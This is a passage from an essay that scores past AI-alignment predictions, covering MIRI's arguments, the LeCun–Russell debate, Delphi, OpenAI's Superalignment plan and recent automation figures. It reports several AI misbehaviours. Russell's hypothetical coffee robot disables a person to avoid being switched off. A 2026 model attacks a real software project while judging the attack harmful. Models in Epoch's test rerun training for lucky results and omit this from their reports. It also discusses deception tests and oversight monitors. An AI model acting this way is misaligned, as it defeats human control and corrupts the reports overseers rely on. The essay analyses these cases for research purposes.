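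These findings are enough to score the slogan, taken literally, as "not met", but they don't show whether AI as a whole has become more or less biased since 2018. Some products have certainly improved. IBM still publishes an explainer, *What is algorithmic bias?* (Jonker and Rogers, 2024; updated July 2026), which warns that biased algorithms can lead to harmful decisions and perpetuate discrimination.

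## Language models that answer moral questions

From about 2007, Yudkowsky and others at the institute that became MIRI argued that progress would be much harder than it looked, because human values were too complicated for anyone to spell out to a machine. Chatbots now answer everyday moral questions sensibly, although nobody spelled the values out for them, and people disagree about whether this shows that these researchers were wrong.

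### A wish with too many exceptions

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the argument with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

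The user could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. More rules would have to cover her health, her state of mind, the family dog and the lives of her rescuers. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought such a morality was finite but very large, and that writing it out case by case was as hopeless as programming chess by storing a move for every possible position.

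He also doubted that training a machine on examples would solve the problem. He made this point to Hibbard, objecting that a machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

### The 2019 exchange

By 2019 well-known AI researchers were arguing about this in public. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected in a Facebook thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

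Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Pressing the button raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so pressing is the better choice even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would leave out a safeguard. If the robot loses 100 points for disabling a person, pressing the button scores −99 and the problem disappears. He said the behaviours Russell feared were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that engineers could add more terms when new problems appeared. The penalty works for a harm that someone has foreseen. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly, which was also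 the lesson of the burning building.

Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and installing them in a machine. He pointed out that Facebook had once maximised clicks and later had to stop. LeCun considered both the mistake and its correction ordinary.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, took a position between them. He thought it was unclear whether people could handle the problem, but reasonable to expect that they eventually would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 percent risk of failure when the stakes were existential.

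Nobody in the thread gave a date, so their forecasts can't be scored. LeCun did anticipate one development well when he said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave without rewriting code. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later used to train chatbots, works in roughly this way. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. RLHF doesn't refute Russell, because developers still find faults and retrain their models.

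### What human text supplied

RLHF would have achieved little with a machine that knew nothing about people. Language models get most of their knowledge of people from an earlier stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. For example, a model will predict better if it gives "furious" a higher probability than "delighted" after the words "When Maria found out that her sister had read her diary, she was…" Over billions of such sentences, the model learns patterns in what people resent, forgive and admire, because those patterns help it predict what people write.

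Training language models on text removed the need for a list of exceptions. A user who asks a chatbot how to get an old woman out of a burning building doesn't have to mention that she should survive, because the model's training text includes many rescues, and nearly all of them are meant to save someone's life.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a system called Delphi online. A visitor typed in a situation and got back a short verdict, such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how it works.

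Delphi's developers started with a Google language model that had 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Researchers had already trained it further on common-sense questions. The developers then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them from an existing collection about everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white Americans. Delphi took ordinary English as input, whereas the Andersons' program had learned from four medical cases that people had already converted into scores.

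Delphi could also adjust to context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On judgements the team had held back from training, Delphi matched the human label 92.8 percent of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent when the prompt included examples, and the later GPT-4 reached 79.5 percent without examples.

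The comparison favors Delphi, because its training and test questions came from the same collections. GPT-3's large improvement from a few examples suggests that it had scored lower partly because it had not been shown the kind of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on only 0.1 percent of the examples, or at most 1,700. That is too few to teach it about libraries, funerals, lawnmowers and everything else in the test, so most of what it needed must have come from its earlier training on text.

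According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine", but visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. It rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking a question.

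Press coverage had emphasized the accuracy figure, as in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Most of the test items were everyday situations rather than dilemmas, and average accuracy on such items is weak evidence of how the system handles questions that visitors invent to trip it up. The researchers had warned that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, giving the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

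The 2025 paper describes Delphi as a predictor of what its American participants would judge, and does not endorse those judgements as correct. To search systematically for bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3 percent of all the statements, and about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers wrote that people "should have" each right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 percent, so some of the errors probably reflected how the world is and not what the model had learned about how it ought to be. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

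Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. They collected human judgements on questions that the public demo had got wrong and retrained the system, which reduced the 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. They also built a hybrid version to handle questions like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs:

1. The program rewords the situation and splits it into parts, here the genocide and the jobs.
2. Delphi judges each part and each rewording.
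3. A separate set of ten moral rules, including one against killing, supplies further judgements.
4. The program looks for contradictions among all these judgements and chooses the verdict that fits best with the rest.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, so the hybrid brings back some of the explicit principles the Andersons used. The narrow claim that Delphi can usually predict its participants' judgements scores "met", but the term "moral machine" is too vague to score.

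### Models against lay people and philosophers

Predicting people's moral verdicts is a limited test of moral competence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare this test to one in mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. They therefore asked models and people to pick out the features that mattered in moral cases, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify missing information.

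In the first experiment, six language models and 22 lay people responded to 12 cases from published research. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without having to decide which verdict was right. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and every model did significantly better on at least one.

The second experiment used 12 new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded wording and left the important details among irrelevant ones, as in life. They also added responses from professional moral philosophers, and 586 new judges compared the responses in pairs. The table shows the chance that a judge would prefer the model's response to a lay person's on the first task, picking out what matters, converted from the researchers' estimates. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

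| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

In the second experiment, where nobody had highlighted the moral features for them, three models did worse than the lay people, though none of the models differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Familiarity may also have helped the models in the first experiment, since the published cases could have been in their training data.

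The differences are modest, and the human side had an advantage because the researchers entered only the best of several human responses for each case. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task, which may mean that training in ethics doesn't help with such cases, or that the judges, who were also lay people, didn't recognise when it helped. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Even these models could discuss an everyday moral problem about as well as a thoughtful member of the public.

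### Were the pessimists wrong?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they previously had. He accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and that getting a machine to care about those values was a further problem, which GPT-4 had not solved.

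His claim was about something in between, which MIRI called value identification. A machine might understand what people value and still keep silent or lie about it, so value identification requires a function that programmers can use, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was close to providing one at the level of an average person, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. It also generally did what users meant, unlike the Outcome Pump.

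Yudkowsky replied below Barnett's post that he had "never since 1996 thought that it would be hard" to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting values into its preferences, and that a good predictive model helped with that only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise and that Yudkowsky was arguing against someone else's claim.

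Bensinger addressed the usable function more directly. He pointed out that a programmer can also write a short program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good, and that nobody thinks this makes alignment easier. He asked what, specifically, GPT-4 would let people do. One reader suggested making AI systems reason in written language so that people could read their thinking. That is a real benefit, and a model is also much more useful than a stranger on the phone because a program can consult it millions of times a day about details no stranger would have time to hear.

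It is less clear that such a function would be safe for a powerful system to maximise. Bengio raised a similar difficulty in 2019, when LeCun proposed using one AI to set another's objectives. Bengio said that learned judges tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work well. A model may rate ordinary outcomes as reliably as a person does and still give a high rating to some bizarre outcome that only a very thorough search would find. Yudkowsky meant his smiley faces as an example of this. A current chatbot would easily recognise a galaxy full of them as a bad outcome, but it might still rate some other bad outcome highly.

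Another commenter explained why the old argument from complexity is weaker now but still applies. If a system knows nothing about people, a goal such as "do what people value" takes a lot of information to specify. Once the system has a detailed model of people, the goal can be little more than a pointer to part of that model. But "do what people will rate highly" can be just as short, and the two goals may earn the same reward in training. Developers then have to find out which one the system has learned.

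### What the old texts say

Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of human values and that its central example, the Outcome Pump, was not an AI. The text largely supports him. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so its failure cannot show what an intelligent machine would fail to understand. The essay also concludes that a safe genie must share its user's values, which requires more than knowing them. Even in *Creating Friendly AI*, he had assumed that anyone able to build a dangerous AI would already have solved the general problem of learning.

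Other MIRI texts support Barnett. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first problem he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares said most of the critical work was in designing a good way for the machine to learn values and in correctly connecting the result to the part that chooses actions.

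MIRI warned in its 2017 technical agenda that a system clever enough to work out its operators' goals would not necessarily pursue them. It also said that writing those goals out in full was implausible even for simple tasks, so a machine would have to learn them from data. The second point describes fairly well what developers later did.

The pessimists were wrong about the order of events. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger argued that programmers could not just tell a young AI to become friendly, because there would be "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant, and that by the time the AI was intelligent enough to understand, its goals would already be fixed. In 2010, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Machines learned to understand English sentences years before anyone had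 built a superintelligence. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that this would happen so early, and that it changed some of their models of AI.

Yudkowsky is therefore right about what he expected a superintelligence to know, and Barnett is right that MIRI had also treated conveying values as a serious, separate problem. That problem now looks easier, at least up to the standard of ordinary human judgement. Developers can use a model's grasp of language while they are still shaping its behaviour, which the older arguments had mostly ruled out. How much easier this makes alignment as a whole depends on how hard it is to get a machine to act on what it knows, which Soares has long considered the larger part of the problem.

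### Knowing and doing

It is hard to tell from conversation alone whether a model has values or only predicts them. One critic of MIRI's position asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences, given that training changes how it behaves. A commenter closer to MIRI conceded that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but questioned whether they would keep doing so under pressure. This commenter would be more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) without separate filters.

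In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the test and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often judged that attacking would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm does not explain the attacks well.

The prediction that machines would come to know human values is rated "met" in the sense Yudkowsky and his colleagues intended, which was that a machine could predict what people would approve of. The systems that met it were far weaker than the ones they had in mind. The evidence is strongest for everyday situations described in English and weaker for cultures that contributed little to the training data.

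The prediction that knowing human values would be enough to make a machine safe is rated "not met". Some of MIRI's critics had argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be too intelligent to misread its instructions disastrously. A model that recognises an act as harmful and still commits it is a counterexample to the idea that understanding guarantees good behaviour. It is plausible that a machine which understands people is easier to train to behave well, and this weaker claim fits how reliably chatbots carry out ordinary requests. It is not yet known whether the claim will hold for much more capable systems.

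## OpenAI's goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline for getting machines to act on what they know about human values, the part of the problem that language models had left open. The company gave the job to a new Superalignment team led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, who had co-written an influential early paper on RLHF. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike compared the machine he worried about to a "really, really competent sociopath" who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

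### What would have counted as success

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company had no way to control a superintelligence and believed one could arrive within the decade. It gave itself until July 2027 to solve the core technical challenges, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Leike explained that this covered both the machines OpenAI had and those it had ordered. The pledge was for a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the amount pledged in 2023 would be 2.5 percent of it by 2026.

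OpenAI was unusually clear about what "solved" meant. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included persuading other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had been solved. Leike gave the same test in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He thought researchers could too easily convince themselves that they had done a good job, and he wanted outside auditors to look at the data and the code.

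He also limited the team's task to working out how to align one AI system with one set of human values. Other people would have to decide whose values those should be, and stop anyone from misusing the system or building an unaligned one.

This standard differs from Carlsmith's, under which nobody has solved alignment until superintelligent agents exist. OpenAI could meet its goal before anyone built such an agent, as long as experts agreed that its methods would work. The goal can therefore be scored in 2027, though the experts could be wrong.

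### The deadline and Leike's confidence

Leike told 80,000 Hours that the four-year goal was a compromise. Nobody knew how much time there was, so the team chose "an ambitious deadline that we still think we could actually meet". He didn't say in either interview how likely he thought the team was to meet it.

On AXRP, Leike put the chance that "some version" of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. The host, Daniel Filan, had mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15 percent chance of success. Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be much harder. Both numbers could be reasonable, since the 85 percent was not an estimate of OpenAI's odds of meeting its deadline.

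In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leike said the plan was "pretty likely going to work, actually", but gave no probability. The only figures in the interview were for the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in general. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it between 10 and 90 percent. Leike first objected that the question wasn't useful, then said he would probably give the same range.

Much of Leike's optimism came from how well RLHF had worked. In early tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with it to those of an untuned model about 100 times larger. Leike didn't think RLHF would work on a superintelligence, but he argued that its success should count for something, since he would have had to become more pessimistic if the first serious attempt at alignment had failed. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how much success on easy tasks should count when the worry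 is about hard ones.

The 85 percent estimate is one of the few stated probabilities in this record. It has no deadline, so it is still open, and "some version" is vague enough that people might never agree on whether it came true.

### Why human ratings would stop working

RLHF relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones. Leike's usual example was computer code, in which people are bad at finding bugs. Suppose a program has ten bugs and a reviewer can find six. A model that avoids all ten gets the same rating as one that avoids only those six, so the ratings don't favour learning to avoid bugs in general over learning to avoid only the ones a reviewer will notice. As programs get longer, reviewers will miss more bugs.

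Raters have a similar problem with facts. They reward false statements that they believe, which encourages the model to make things up. Because they can't reliably reward true statements that they don't know to be true, for example in biology, training also encourages the model to leave out accurate information it could provide.

### An AI system to do the research

Leike did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and suspected that it might be beyond anyone alive. He proposed that people first solve the easier problem of aligning an AI system about as good at alignment research as the best humans, then run many copies of it. The copies would work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

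The plan needed almost complete automation to succeed, and Leike wanted to automate at least 99 percent of the tasks. If people must do the rest and their time is the bottleneck, automating 90 percent of the tasks allows at most ten times the output, 99 percent a hundred times, and 99.9 percent a thousand times.

He divided the tasks into two groups. One was ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected other people to automate anyway. The other was specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments to run when experts disagree about the most promising direction. His team's job was to make a system trustworthy enough to help with the second group, not to make it more intelligent.

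The main training method was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In the simplest version, a second model criticizes the work. A person who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once shown the line. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, people checking summaries found about 50 percent more flaws when they had a model's criticisms to read. Once the second model is reliable, the person can use it to help supervise a system that does harder work.

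The team also had a way to measure whether the critic was leaving out flaws it could detect. Researchers plant flaws in good work, then train one copy of a model to tell the flawed versions from the sound ones and ask another copy to criticise them in words. If the first copy spots 90 of 100 flaws and the second mentions only 60, the gap of 30 suggests that the model can detect problems it isn't reporting. Leike liked this test because it works on tasks where no human knows the right answer.

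Filan pointed out that researchers might accidentally train a critic to write criticisms that merely sound good to people, and that with its help they would become even better at choosing things that sound good. Leike called this a valid concern and said that whether it would happen was one of the main things the team had to find out. Bengio had made much the same complaint about learned judges in 2019.

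The team planned to keep some tests out of training, because a model trained on a test will learn to pass it. One test would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, though most of the explanations were poor. Another test would be to train a deceptive model on purpose and see whether the other tests detected it. The model's secret aim would be harmless, such as running a particular line of code that does nothing.

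The automated researcher would get small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and people would combine the results. This might make it less capable than a system trained to run whole projects, but Leike didn't mind because it would not have to compete with anyone's product.

### Would the researcher have to be aligned already?

Filan put the objection of the plan's critics to Leike. A machine that can solve alignment has to be creative, plan towards goals and understand very well how an AI might deceive people. That combination is dangerous, so someone has to align the machine before using it. If OpenAI could already do that, it was unclear what would be left for the machine to solve.

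Leike answered that much work would remain. A superintelligence would have to be safe at every kind of task, not only research, and people would want much stronger assurance than tests can give, perhaps including mathematical guarantees. He also thought that a system might develop the skills needed for useful research before the dangerous ones, such as lying consistently or copying itself out of the laboratory, and that the team could measure both. He added that a system could do short tasks without having long-term goals of its own.

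Filan found that last point hard to reconcile with automating 99.9 percent of the research, since choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project. Leike replied that the system's instructions could describe the project's aims, while people rewarded it based on how promising each suggestion looked rather than on how the project turned out years later.

This answers the charge that the plan is circular, but it doesn't resolve the first step, in which people must build a trustworthy automated researcher, and recognise that it is trustworthy, using methods they devised themselves. Leike accepted this and had set aside about two years for that step.

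Whether the first step is possible depends largely on Leike's claim that judging research is easier than doing it. He compared judging research to choosing a smartphone, which is far easier than building one. But a buyer discovers within days that a phone is bad, while a flawed alignment method might work well on today's systems and fail only on a more capable one, when the mistake is hardest to correct. Leike also compared it to peer review, but conceded that fake research has sometimes survived peer review for decades.

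He also argued that automation would help safety research more than capabilities research, because far fewer people worked on safety. That depends on how companies allocate the automation. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and each group gets 10,000 automated researchers, the alignment group would grow from a tenth of the capabilities group's size to about nine tenths. If automation instead multiplied each group's output by 100, the ratio would stay at one to ten. The pledge of computing power was therefore central to the plan.

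### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result came in December 2023 from a group led by Collin Burns. People supervising a superintelligence would be teaching a system more capable than themselves, so the researchers tested an analogous situation by having a small model teach a large one.

OpenAI's researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new questions. They trained a large model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do without the errors. If the large model trained on the flawed labels merely learned to reproduce them, it would be no more accurate than the small model.

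They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the large model would get 90 percent if trained on correct answers. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap, because (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. One that scores 84 percent has recovered 80 percent of it.

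When the teacher was a model at about GPT-2's level and the student was GPT-4, plain training recovered roughly half the gap on a set of standard language tasks. The researchers then added a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. This raised the figure to nearly 80 percent, so the student had evidently learned something about the tasks that the teacher had not.

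The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their products. Plain training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on that task. On chess puzzles, the student benefited less as the difference between the two models grew. This is discouraging because the difference between people and a superintelligence could be very large.

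The researchers also warned that the comparison might make the method look better than it is. Large models are trained on so much human writing that they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's. That writing also contains solutions to tasks like those in the test, whereas no one has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability. As Leike had promised, the experiment turned a vague question into one that researchers could measure and improve on, but it didn't supply a method that anyone could trust with a superintelligence.

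### The end of the team

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days to a largely new board that didn't include Sutskever. Earlier that year, Leike had mentioned the board's power to block a dangerous release as one of OpenAI's safeguards.

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised fifth of its computing power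 and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Leike said in 2023 that the computing power was for the problem of aligning superintelligence, not only for his team, so OpenAI could still argue that other groups were using it. OpenAI has published no accounts that would show this.

Leike continued the research at Anthropic, a rival company, which he joined within weeks to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research. In January 2026 he published an essay arguing that alignment increasingly looked solvable.

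### How close automated research is

By mid-2026, AI agents could do much of the work in Leike's first group of tasks. They were considerably worse at taking a research project from an idea to a result.

The most direct test comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch judged their methods against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

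Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew.

The models' write-ups are more worrying for Leike's plan than their scores are. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat its true average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Epoch couldn't tell how much of this was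 deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

The human reviewers caught it, which supports Leike's view that checking is easier than doing. But they had to go through each result carefully, even on a task with a numerical score, which alignment research often lacks. If a model exaggerated how well a new safety method worked, a reviewer would have less to check the claim against.

Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still did not match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating its own research, though they also found that progress was exceptionally fast. The test covered only one task and a handful of models, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly finds, in two case studies, that agents make progress where success is easy to verify and fall short on more open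 questions.

Anthropic's own figures look more impressive. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of each was automated. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

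"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task while people supervise. Even if Claude did that 26 percent without any human work, output would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times as high, by the earlier arithmetic. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead. But 1.35 times is far below the hundredfold increase that Leike wanted, and the 26 percent covers all AI research, not just alignment.

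When a company uses its own model to estimate its own automation, the estimate also needs outside checking. Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR, an evaluation group, has since attempted such a check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a separate METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

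Scalable oversight has become routine. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them reach a person, according to IT之家. Because no human team could read them all, the arrangement depends on how well the AI picks those 50, which is the problem Leike's team set out to solve.

### Scoring the milestones

On AXRP, Leike worked backwards from the deadline to say where the team would want to be along the way.

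| Milestone | Date | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have techniques they trust to align an automated researcher, and the rest is mostly engineering | Mid-2025 | Not met |
| The automated researcher is mostly finished, "assuming the capabilities are there" | Mid-2026 | Not met, but neither was the condition |
| The core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence are solved | July 2027 | Still open |

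The first milestone required confidence, so a collection of promising methods doesn't meet it. Developers now use several of the techniques on Leike's list. But if they had known by mid-2025 how to make an automated researcher trustworthy, leading models probably wouldn't be disguising failed experiments more than a year later.

Leike attached a condition to the second milestone. He said that if models weren't yet capable enough, the project "might take longer, but for the best reasons", since the danger would also be further away. The date passed without the automated researcher, but Epoch's results suggest that models weren't capable enough in mid-2026, so the miss is weak evidence about Leike's judgement.

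Seven months remain before the final deadline. Meeting it would take both a solution and a scientific community persuaded by it, and nothing like that agreement exists. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that aligning and controlling superintelligent systems would need more technical work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that whether alignment could be solved in a future where AI builds its own successors unaided is "something we are least certain about". A sudden success can't be ruled out, given how quickly AI has settled famous problems in mathematics this year. But computers could check the proofs in those cases, and nobody has a comparable check for alignment.

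OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn or repeated the goal. In October 2025 Altman announced a newer internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might "totally fail". That goal is for AI research in general, and its date is almost two years after Leike had hoped to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished.

### Does a disbanded team count as a failed prediction?

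Closing the team didn't end OpenAI's goal, which belonged to the whole company and to which it had expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI also never forecast that it would succeed. Its firmest prediction was that "a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem", and this remains untested because the effort ended after less than a quarter of the planned time, apparently without the planned resources. Nor is the team's end evidence that alignment is hopeless, since the team fell apart over priorities and computing power, not because the research had stalled.

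This kind of failure still matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on such an announcement. Suppose a reader in 2023 had given a fully funded four-year effort a 40 percent chance of success, and thought there was a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would sustain one. That reader should have put the chance of success by that route at 20 percent. The public argument was almost entirely about whether a funded effort would succeed. Whether OpenAI would sustain one was at least as uncertain, and outsiders had some evidence about it, since the company was selling a very popular product and its safety team would be competing with that product for chips.

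Leike partly anticipated this when he told AXRP that he feared a situation in which experts still had doubts about a system while every week of delay cost the company a great deal of money. He also said that the team was "accountable to that goal" and would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. The people who made that commitment have left or moved to other work, and OpenAI has not said who will report on the result in July 2027.

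## Claims of 2025 and 2026 that alignment is solvable or nearly solved

By January 2026 Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he argued that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", but he called aligning a superintelligence unsolved. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced.

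Leike was more confident about building a trustworthy automated alignment researcher, the smaller task he had set his team at OpenAI. He wrote that it was "in sight", but gave no date.

### How far each claim goes

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, went further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that AI systems are already learning to do what their developers intend and that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He was "fairly convinced" of this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job that December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

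He claims that the present kind and amount of effort will be enough, although his title suggests that nobody has to do anything. He wanted developers to keep doing "all the obvious things", and later told Anthropic's researchers that the world would be in terrible shape if everyone working on alignment stopped.

According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. A 5 percent chance of extinction would still be an enormous risk. But the change divides the odds by about twelve, measured between the midpoints of the two ranges, so he must have found the new evidence very persuasive. He thinks current models are more aligned than he anticipated, and he is hopeful about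 using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that people can build AI safely and that the right choices can make its risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei has also stated a goal for 2027 about seeing inside models.

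Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on companies to slow down and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time to advance alignment.

Others also distinguish between whether people can solve the problem and whether they will. Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

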